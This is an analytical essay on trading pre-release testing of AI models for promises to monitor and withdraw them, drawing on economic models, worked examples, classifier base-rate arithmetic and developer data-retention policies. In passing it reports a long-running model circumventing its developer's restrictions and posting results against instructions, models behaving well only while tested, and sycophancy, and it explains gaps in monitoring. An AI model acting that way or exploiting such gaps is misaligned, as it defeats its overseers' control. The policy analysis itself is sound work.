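# When a promise to monitor and withdraw an AI model justifies releasing it earlier

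## Releasing a model earlier in exchange for a promise to monitor it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rarely finish testing a model before they release it, because a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone could test in advance and each extra month of testing keeps a useful product off the market. Many developers release a model with some risks unexamined and promise to monitor it, and to restrict or withdraw it if it does harm. This *monitoring promise* is part of an exchange in which the public gets the model sooner and the developer takes on the work of finding and undoing the harms that testing missed.

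Whether this is a good bargain for the public depends partly on the kind of harm, because some harms can't be undone by the time anyone notices them. It also depends on the promise's *credibility*, the probability that the developer will restrict or withdraw the model when the agreed sign of harm appears. A working power to withdraw the model can replace some testing, and under simple assumptions one can calculate how much.

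### How a model is tested, released and retired

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored in files as a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which are set by training and determine how the model answers a request. After training, testers run evaluations, which are prepared tasks that measure, for instance, how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. They also "red-team" the model, trying to provoke bad behaviour. Company staff usually work with a model before outsiders do, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response. External deployment means giving customers access to the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model).

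After release, developers update the model, connect it to new tools and change the limits on its use, and customers build it into their own products. Eventually a newer model replaces it and the developer retires it. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore an earlier version, which is called a *rollback*. *Withdrawal* goes further by ending access to a released model for some or all users. In a *recall*, a term familiar from cars, an authority orders or supervises the withdrawal or repair of products already in users' hands.

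Whether a developer can monitor and withdraw a model depends on who holds its weights. A *hosted model* runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests and receive answers without getting the files, so the developer can cut off their access, as happened when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working and nobody can recall them. If someone steals or leaks a hosted model's weights, its developer may be unable to recall those copies either.

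### The case for releasing early

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons why tests before release will miss some harms. Methods of risk assessment are young, and a model can be used in a huge number of ways. Some risks arise only when the model interacts with other systems and inventive criminals in the real world. A deceptive model might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Other harms, such as the effects of job losses in a critical industry, take time to develop.

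A model can also become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights, because users find new ways to draw out its capabilities. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour after a long period of safe use. The old limit had made autonomous software agents impractical because they stalled a few minutes into each hour. Under the new limit, agents thrive, and journalists soon discover that someone is using them to destabilise the government of a small country. People testing the product as first sold would have had no reason to look for this.

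The fullest recent example from a developer is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model kept trying when it met obstacles that had stopped earlier models, and some of its attempts went around OpenAI's restrictions. Existing evaluations had not revealed this tendency. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action alone. When it replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior"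 and that testing therefore needs to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

That is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for early public release, because the users were closely monitored OpenAI employees and no paying customer lost a service because of the pause.

Delay also does harm, but to different people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalled that his father had died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slower development in that essay, so he was not using the example to press for speed. If a model would hasten medical research, each month of waiting harms patients, and no incident report will ever list them. Developers, meanwhile, lose ground to competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,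 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment (how far its behaviour accords with human intentions). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose American contestants are rarely more than a few months apart. The public has much more reason to care about the patients' loss than about which company comes first, but a developer's case for early release can easily conflate the two.

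OpenAI uses the term *iterative deployment* for releasing models step by step and learning from each one. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes and discusses a statement in which the company says it does this to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits into people's hands. The argument assumes that AI improves continuously, so that experience with today's system helps prepare for the next one. If ability jumps instead, lessons from one model may not carry over to the next, and the behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model suggests that sometimes they do not.

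In the same statement, OpenAI said it had been too cautious with GPT-2, a language model whose full version it held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, The Decoder reported. He argued that OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and was sensible given what anyone knew at the time. The disagreement shows that "iterative deployment" can mean either widening access in small steps, with a chance to stop at each one, or releasing to everybody and correcting afterwards. GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so stopping between steps was the only control OpenAI had.

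### The case against it

Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, which is too late for some harms. O'Brien and colleagues considered a user who gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Closing the user's account may contain the damage if the developer notices at once, but not if the user has already circulated the design. Withdrawing the model can then prevent only later cases. Speed matters even when the damage is purely financial. O'Brien and colleagues cited the faulty trading software that cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012.

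OpenAI reports a harmless example of this. Its long-running model posted a technical result to a public website against instructions. The company quickly closed the posting, but other participants and a competitor's model had already used the method in their own work. OpenAI had full control of its model throughout but could not retrieve what the model had posted.

The developer may also fail to keep the promise. A developer that withdraws a model can expect to lose income and anger customers, who can switch to rivals. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would grow less willing to pull a model as customers built on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that produced false statements, after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that neither had been available long enough for other products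 to depend on it. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do today with a model that thousands of businesses use.

Another objection is that the promise can weaken the testing it is meant to supplement. Competition gives developers a motive to play down risks before release, and being able to withdraw the model later makes that easier to excuse. O'Brien and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 and found mixed signs, with some companies delaying products for safety evaluations and others rushing them out. They did not know how large the effect was.

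By late 2026 some developers had begun doing more before release. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that Anthropic had halted general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A week earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had described alarm among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Under such a rule, a developer could not use a promise of later fixes to justify releasing a model above the threshold.

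Better testing could also leave fewer harms to be discovered only once people use a model. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI announced a method that recreates the conditions of real service before launch, with older models standing in for newer ones. It is unclear how much the method catches, and a simulation built from older models seems most likely to miss what is new about the next one.

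### An early plan for taking models back

When *Deployment corrections* appeared in the autumn of 2023, most applied work on catastrophic AI risk concerned what to check before release. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to prepare for those checks to fail. They borrowed the approach from cybersecurity, where firms plan for break-ins they expect. A company would prepare, monitor, act and then recover. It could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid certain applications or, as a last resort, shut the model down entirely.

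Much of the plan has to be settled beforehand. In the pathogen example, the company would first define what counts as a sign of danger, such as proof that someone is using the model to design a novel pathogen. If it saw that sign, it would call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model. The plan also includes a standing team in charge, contracts that allow the developer to cut access, and backup systems for users whom an interruption could harm. All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model. For open-weight models, the paper calls such restrictions "largely unenforceable".

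They acknowledged that they had left some questions open, including who should have the authority to order a shutdown and what could persuade a company to shut down its model if no other company did and its customers would go elsewhere.

### Four questions about the promise

A monitoring promise can break at several points, and each suggests a question to put to a developer who makes one.

1. Will anyone see the harm? The time between the first harm and the developer's recognition of it is the *detection lag*, and damage accumulates for as long as it lasts.
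2. Will someone decide to act? A promise needs a *trigger*, the finding or event that is supposed to set off a restriction, rollback or withdrawal, and a person with the authority to respond to it.
3. Can the developer still withdraw the model? It needs control of the weights. It also needs users who can manage without the model, and that gets harder with *lock-in*, a state in which leaving a product costs its users more than staying, even if a better or safer one exists.
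4. Can anyone force the developer to act? A law might do it, or a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking the promise costly or impossible.

Evidence that a developer can withdraw a model is not evidence that it would, or vice versa. The developer of a hosted model may have a switch that works perfectly but stand to lose a quarter's revenue by using it. The developer of an open-weight model may sincerely regret the release but be unable to reverse it. A successful shutdown drill therefore doesn't show whether the company would accept the losses of a real shutdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, noted in passing that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". He holds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On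 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged the same record less favorably, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes does not.

Developers' published safety policies partly address the four questions. Twelve companies had such policies by December 2025, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For seeing harm, nine of the twelve policies set out when or how often to run evaluations, in many cases after release as well as before. For deciding what to do, nine contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting deployment. METR describes the halting conditions as commitments to stop deploying if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready. These commitments are close to a monitoring promise, but they mainly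 govern whether to go ahead with a release, and METR's list of nine common elements has no separate entry for withdrawing a model that customers already use.

The policies do least to compel developers to keep their promises. All twelve mention some form of oversight, internal or external. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for a high-risk model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, so everyone involved belongs to OpenAI. All twelve policies also allow for their own revision, and developers have revised them. Google DeepMind's was already in its third version.

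## How much testing a power to withdraw can replace

A developer can find out whether a product does more good than harm by testing it or by watching people use it. Economists have studied how much to learn from each, mainly for drugs, aircraft and company mergers, and much of their reasoning carries over to AI models. A small numerical example can show how credible a promise to withdraw must be to make up for six months of missing tests.

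### When nobody can undo the release

A government that floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back. If it waits, it may learn what the valley is worth, and it can still build later. Building now gives up the chance to act on that knowledge, so the expected benefits must exceed the expected costs by at least the value of that chance, which economists call the *option value* of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in a 1974 paper on preserving the environment, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to firms deciding whether to make an investment they can't recover.

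Publishing a model's weights, like building the dam, can't be undone. By this argument, a developer needs more confidence before releasing an open-weight model than before offering the same model as a hosted service.

Another assumption in the argument is that information arrives while one waits. This is partly true for AI, because tests improve and researchers learn from other models. But researchers can't learn about a harm by waiting if it appears only when people use the product.

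### When only use can reveal the harm

Ottaviani and Wickelgren studied such a regulator in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (2023). The regulator decides whether to allow an activity whose effect on society nobody yet knows. If it blocks the activity, it learns nothing. If it allows the activity, everyone learns the effect after a first period, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo the activity at a cost. It does so only if the harm still to come exceeds that cost.

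One example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European regulators approved in 2014. The European Commission expected the two services to be harder to integrate technically than critics claimed, but Facebook later integrated them substantially. Regulators could have been sure of the effects only by letting the purchase go ahead.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren found that the regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do net harm on average and if undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. If undoing it would cost less than that, the regulator should allow even an activity that it expects to be harmful on average, because it can stop the activity if it turns out badly and otherwise let it continue. The threshold is higher if the activity would continue for a long time after the review, because what the regulator has learned is then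 useful for longer.

If the average outcome is held fixed, the threshold also rises with uncertainty. Any worsening of the bad outcomes then comes with an improvement in the good ones. The result does not always favour releasing the least understood AI models. If researchers discover a new way for a model to cause a catastrophe, and nothing good to offset it, the average falls and the case for release weakens.

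When stopping an activity is expensive, the regulator will also let some harmful activities continue. These do too little harm to justify the expense of stopping them, even though, in hindsight, the regulator should never have allowed them.

### Combining tests with experience

An AI developer can usually learn about a system from both testing and use. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) covers both in one mathematical model. A product is either good or bad, and q is the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is good. While on the market, a good product brings society a steady gain and a bad one a steady loss. Testing costs money and produces noisy evidence. As the evidence accumulates, q tends to rise if the product is good and fall if it is bad, but the noise causes many reversals.

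Suppose first that a planner who cares about everyone's gains and losses makes all the decisions. The best policy uses three cutoffs, which in rising order are s*, z* and S*:

1. As long as q lies between s* and S*, the planner keeps testing.
2. If q falls to s*, the planner abandons the product.
3. If q reaches S*, the planner releases it and goes on learning from its use, perhaps at a different speed.
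4. If q later falls to z*, the planner withdraws the product for good.

Because S* is higher than z*, a product can stay on the market at a level of confidence that would not have justified its release. The planner can respond to doubt before release by testing more, but withdrawal is final in this model, so after release the planner can only keep the product or lose it permanently. Real developers can also repair an AI model and bring it back, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. A developer that can do this should be more willing than the planner to withdraw a model.

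The planner will even keep a product that currently looks more likely to lose than to gain, because continued use might vindicate it. Henry and colleagues derive a formula for how far this patience goes. Written in terms of odds (q divided by 1 − q), it is:

odds at withdrawal = (loss per month if bad ÷ gain per month if good) × (R − 1) ÷ (R + 1), where R = √(1 + 4r/μ)

Here r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and μ measures the speed of learning after release. The first bracket is the break-even point. If a good product gains 10 a month and a bad one loses 100, the product breaks even when the odds that it is good are 10 to 1, or q is about 0.91. The remaining factor is always below one. If it equals one-fifth, the planner withdraws the product when the odds fall to 2 to 1, or q to about 0.67. If learning then becomes six times faster, the cutoff drops to about 0.32.

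Better monitoring therefore justifies keeping a product on the market at a lower q, because decisive evidence will come soon. A bad product may still leave the market earlier, since its q falls faster. A developer could abuse this reasoning by always asking to wait for a little more evidence, which is a good reason to fix the withdrawal trigger in advance.

S* is the most important cutoff here, because a lower S* means less testing before release. Henry and colleagues state no general result on how S* changes with the speed of learning after release, but the extremes are clear. If the planner learned nothing from use, a mistaken release would never come to light, and S* would be as high as for an irreversible decision. The planner would have no reason to test at all if use revealed a bad product instantly and withdrawal were free. Between these extremes, S* probably falls as learning gets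 faster, at least in most cases.

In an appendix to the 2018 version of the paper, Henry and colleagues proved that as the cost of withdrawal rises, the planner demands more confidence before release, gives up on more products during testing and tolerates a lower q before withdrawing. Once that cost is as large as all the future harm of a bad product, discounted to the present, the planner never withdraws anything. Release is then as irreversible as building the dam, even though someone could still switch the product off.

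All of this assumes that evidence comes in gradually. Henry and colleagues also considered a product whose only sign of being bad is a sudden adverse event. Each month without such an event makes the planner more confident in the product. If one occurs, it proves the product bad and the planner withdraws it, but only after the damage is done. More frequent events would reveal a bad product sooner but also cause damage sooner, so faster learning would no longer favour early release.

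This version seems to fit rare and severe AI harms better, and it shows that a clean record can be weak evidence that a product is good. Suppose a product has a 0.9 chance of being good, and a bad one would cause an event once every five years on average. Six months without an event would raise the chance that the product is good only to about 0.91.

### What a firm does with the same choice

In Henry and colleagues' model, a firm left to itself, unlike the planner, releases at once and never withdraws. It earns the same each month whether the product is good or bad, because customers can't make sense of technical evidence of harm. Testing costs the firm money and delays its income, and no result could change what it wants to do. Monitoring is valuable to the planner only because the planner acts on bad news, which the firm in the model has no reason to do. Real firms do lose something when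 their products turn out badly, and Henry and colleagues acknowledge that this would discipline them to some extent.

The law can change the firm's choices by making it pay for harm. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a month to society, of which the firm earns 4, and a bad one costs society 100. If the firm is charged 44 a month for keeping a bad product on the market, it gains 4 from a good product and loses 40 from a bad one. That is the same ratio as society's 10 and 100, so the firm withdraws when the planner would. But its stakes are only two-fifths of society's, so information is less valuable to it, and it is too quick both to give up on doubtful products and to release promising ones. Raising the charge until the firm bears the whole loss of 100 makes it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm while receiving less than half the benefit.

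A regulator could instead commit to ordering withdrawal once q falls to a set level. The firm then pays nothing for past harm but loses its future income, and this threat alone makes it test. The firm always does some testing before release, however much testing costs, because a product released right at the withdrawal level would be withdrawn immediately and earn nothing. It also has a reason to test for longer, because a product released with a higher q can expect more time on the market. So a power to withdraw can make a firm test more, even though it lets the planner test less. This assumes the regulator is certain to use its power, and a developer's own promise would have the same effect only if the developer were equally certain to keep it.

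A regulator with authority over release can set both cutoffs, S* and z*, but the firm still decides how long to keep testing a product that is doing badly. A firm that captures nearly all of a good product's benefit keeps going too long, because it would profit from approval even if the product were bad. Henry and colleagues conclude that the regulator should restrain such a firm with liability. A firm that captures little of the benefit gives up too early, and in that case they conclude that the regulator should drop liability and relax both cutoffs. This supports lenient approval of products with wide public benefits, as AI developers say theirs have, but only if the regulator has no better way to encourage testing. They note that unlimited subsidies for testing would achieve the best outcome without leniency.

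Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) reach a more worrying result in *Regulation and responsible innovation*. In their model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and the regulator can investigate only after release. If the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently after release, the firm does not investigate. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so the firm's investigation could only lead to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans a product whose harm is unknown, but if the harm is known, it fines the firm so heavily that the firm would keep no profit.

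The two models reach different conclusions about whether oversight after release encourages testing because they make different assumptions about what happens when evidence is missing. Henry and colleagues' firm needs good evidence to stay on the market, while Figueroa and colleagues' firm gains nothing by finding out whether its product is harmful. This lends some support to O'Brien and colleagues' concern that the ability to correct a release later weakens the testing before it. It also suggests that treating missing evidence as grounds for restricting a product could help. Figueroa and colleagues find that a power to ban without proof of harm can make firms investigate, but that it also leads to some mistaken bans. However, their results are for products that are hard to modify once the harm is known, and developers can often repair an AI model.

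Firms can also influence how hard a release is to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm facing a possible reversal will make reversal harder than is good for society, because the regulator is then less likely to order it. They suggest that Facebook's integration of WhatsApp with its own platform had this effect. An AI developer could do something similar by encouraging customers to build a model deeply into their products, although it would have commercial reasons to do that anyway. A regulator could remove the incentive by committing to reverse any release the firm had made needlessly hard to undo, but it may be unable to define "needlessly hard" in advance.

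The threat of reversal can also deter a firm from starting an activity that would benefit society on average, if the firm expects to bear heavy costs whenever the regulator changes its mind. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's preferred solution is to compensate the firm. Without compensation, the regulator may do better to promise not to revisit its decision.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI model has a 0.1 probability of being harmful. Counting everyone's gains and losses, it yields 10 a month if it is sound and loses 100 a month if it is harmful. It will be obsolete in 24 months. Six months of testing would settle whether it is harmful.

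If the developer tests first, it releases the model only if it is sound, with 18 useful months left. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 × 18 = 162. If the developer releases now and never withdraws the model, the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 × 24 = 216 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 × 24 = 240, for a total of −24, so testing first is better.

Now suppose the developer promises to withdraw the model if it proves harmful. Let c, the promise's credibility, be the probability that the developer withdraws a harmful model after two months rather than leaving it in use to the end. Withdrawal avoids 22 months of harm, a total of 2,200. The model has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, so the promise adds 220c to the value of early release, bringing it to −24 + 220c. Early release beats testing only if c is at least 0.85.

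Even an 80% chance of withdrawal doesn't meet that standard, because the harmful model does 2,400 of damage if the developer breaks its promise, compared with 200 if the developer withdraws it as promised.

The same calculation shows how much testing a given level of credibility can replace. Each month of testing reduces expected benefits by 9, so we can work out the longest conclusive test that is still worth waiting for.

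| Credibility (c) | Value of releasing now | Longest test worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | any test that ends before month 24 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 14.4 months |
| 0.85 | 163 | 5.9 months |
| 0.9 | 174 | 4.7 months |
| 1 | 196 | 2.2 months |

Each percentage point of credibility in the promise to withdraw replaces about a week of testing, but even a fully credible promise doesn't replace all of it. A two-month test that settled whether the model is harmful would still be worth running, because the developer needs two months to withdraw a harmful model and the harm during that time is worse than the delay.

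Withdrawal may cause losses, for instance because customers have come to rely on the model. If the loss is 200, early release is worth −24 + 200c, and c must be at least 0.93 to justify it. With 22 months left, a mildly harmful model that lost less than about 9 a month would also not be worth withdrawing.

How much a costly withdrawal matters depends on the alternative to early release. If the developer is certain to withdraw a harmful model, early release beats six months of testing as long as withdrawal costs less than 340. If no test existed and the only alternative were never to release the model, that limit would rise to 1,960. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's regulator faces this second choice, so their case for allowing an activity and reviewing it later is weaker wherever a good test is available.

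Withdrawal cannot prevent or undo some harm. Suppose that c is 1 and withdrawal is free, but that a harmful model also does a single irreversible injury before the developer can react. Before counting that injury, early release is ahead of testing by 196 − 162 = 34. The injury happens one time in ten, so testing is better if the harm from the injury exceeds 340, which is less than one and a half times what a sound model would yield over its whole life. For a catastrophe with a harm of 34,000, a probability of more than one in a thousand would justify the six months of testing, provided that the tests would reveal the danger.

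Two of the assumptions are especially open to question. The first is that withdrawal takes two months, including the detection lag. With c at 0.9, early release loses its advantage if withdrawal takes longer than about 3.3 months. The second is that the model becomes obsolete on a fixed date, so each month of testing is a month of use lost. If the tested model could still be used for a full 24 months, testing first would be worth 216, and even a perfect promise could not justify early release. A fixed date is a reasonable assumption for many AI models because newer ones quickly replace them, but testing only delays some of the benefits.

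### What the example leaves out

Developers may also withdraw sound models by mistake. In the example, a false alarm after two months loses 22 months of benefits. If c is 0.9, early release stops being better than testing once the developer wrongly withdraws more than about 6% of sound models. A developer that reacts to weaker signs of harm will catch more harmful models but also raise more false alarms. A short pause to investigate would lose far fewer benefits than a permanent withdrawal, so being able to restore a model quickly makes a strict promise easier to keep.

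Real tests are also imperfect. Suppose that six months of testing miss one harmful model in five, and that the developer makes the same monitoring promise whether or not it tests first. The credibility needed for early release then falls modestly, from 0.85 to 0.80. The promise now has value whether the developer releases early or tests first, because a tested model may also need to be withdrawn.

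The case for early release becomes much stronger if only use can reveal the harm. More testing would then only delay release, and early release is the best choice once c exceeds about 0.11. This conclusion depends on more testing being uninformative, which a developer in a hurry has an incentive to believe. Developers can sometimes get the information that only use supplies without a public release, as OpenAI did from its own staff. They may also learn things from use that make later models safer, which the example doesn't count.

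Finally, the example treats release as all or nothing. Figueroa and colleagues cite 2024 work by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans, which found that society often does best to adopt a potentially harmful technology gradually. Suppose the developer first gives the model to a tenth of its users for two months and learns as much as it would from all of them. The credibility it needs falls only from 0.85 to 0.84, because a developer that ignores the warning will still go on to release the model to everyone. Gradual release helps far more with irreversible harm. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the small first stage makes it about a tenth as large. If a single malicious user can cause all of it, as in O'Brien and colleagues' pathogen case, a small first stage helps only by making it less likely that such a user has access.

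## What monitoring detects and how quickly

The worked example allowed two months for a developer to notice that a model was harmful and withdraw it. Whether two months is realistic depends heavily on the harm. In April 2025 OpenAI noticed within days that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, but it did not publish estimates of how many users showed signs of delusion or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot until October.

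A developer can find a harm on its own only if it keeps a record of the conversation, software picks that conversation out from millions of others, and someone reads it and recognises what is wrong. Complaints from users and outsiders can alert the developer without these steps.

### From a conversation to a reviewer

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of businesses' API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may include prompts, answers and the results of *classifiers*, programs that sort conversations as harmless or suspicious. Some classifiers run while the model is answering. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that those on Claude Fable 5 can block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions. Other classifiers search stored conversations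 for patterns.

People read very few conversations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can open a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

Reviewers can't always tell from a conversation whether the model did harm. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians judged the model's answers to people in distress. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

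Outsiders sometimes notice problems that a developer's monitoring misses. In April 2026, a tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors were using its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but that the access the contractors used had been open for several weeks. Nearly all the exposure came before Anthropic knew of the problem, so a faster response would have made almost no difference.

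### The arithmetic of rare harms

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and reviewers read conversations at random, the probability that n conversations include no case of it is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 300,000, so reviewers have to read about that many conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At two minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Reviewers might also dismiss one case as a fluke, and for a 95% chance of seeing at least three, they would have to read about 630,000 conversations.

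The harm continues while reviewers read conversations. On a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, it happens 1,000 times a day. A team that reads 10,000 conversations a day needs 30 days to read 300,000, and by then the harm has happened 30,000 times.

A classifier can check every conversation, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The table shows what it would find in 10 million conversations.

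| How often the harm occurs | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

For the harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, only about one flag in 112 is correct. The classifier is still very useful, because reviewers reading conversations at random would find only one case in about 100,000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, they need to read only about 340 flagged conversations. But the developer can't safely act on the flags without a further check. If it banned every flagged user, it would ban about 111 innocent people for each guilty one.

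Suppose a second classifier examines the flagged conversations, again catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 10,090 flags, 81 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct. Together, the two classifiers miss 19 of every 100 harmful conversations, compared with 10 for the first alone. This calculation assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same company built both from similar data.

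False alarms also distort estimates of how common a harm is. In the second row of the table, the classifier flags about 0.11% of conversations when only 0.01% are harmful, so a developer that estimated the harm by counting flags would get eleven times the true rate.

A developer can build a classifier only for a harm that somebody has already thought of. To find other harms, it has to rely on reading randomly chosen conversations and listening to complaints. Some harms also don't show up in any single conversation. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access. Each question could be innocent, so a reviewer who saw them separately would have little reason to worry.

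### Paying to keep the conversations

A developer has to store such questions to connect them, which many business customers don't want. Under *zero data retention*, a developer keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, who become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately.

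Anthropic decided that this was not enough for its most capable models. From June 9, 2026, it kept all prompts to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and all their answers, for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised zero retention. (It already stored ordinary consumers' conversations.) It did this to catch attacks that become visible only across many requests. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work, and a state's espionage campaign may look harmless when each request is viewed alone.

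Anthropic lost business because of this rule. Many companies declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

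Five days after that report, OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing. This system uses software to look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the customer keeps control of the stored text. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

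On September 1 Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention policy after business users raised concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will still search it for signs of serious misuse, but they will send their flags to the customer, whose staff will investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still offered that exemption in late November for customers' internal business applications, while real-time classifiers continued to check all traffic.

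Anthropic accepted a commercial loss to monitor its models, which is better evidence of its intentions than a published policy. But it applied the full rule for less than three months before starting to make exceptions, apparently in part because of competition. This suggests that any monitoring promise one developer makes alone may not last.

The new arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a customer's password, because the customer also wants to catch the thief. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model or would rather not know about misuse. Under OpenAI's system, an alarm's category and severity may be enough to justify suspending an account, but OpenAI needs the customer's help to check whether the alarm was false. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer and model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

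Some conversations never reach the developer. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting on Amazon's cloud service under which Amazon neither stores requests nor shares them with the company that made the model. If a customer builds a product on a model, the product's users will probably complain to the customer first. People run their own copies of open-weight models, so the developer sees none of their conversations and has to rely on researchers, journalists or the police to report harm.

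Even the 30-day rule limits how far back a developer can look. If a harm begins in April and the developer first suspects it in July, the developer will already have deleted the conversations from April and May, except those that its systems flagged at the time or that the law required it to keep.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of giving them honest or useful answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a developer discovering it after release, which involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

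In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

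Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's prepared tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and none of its pre-deployment tests measured it.

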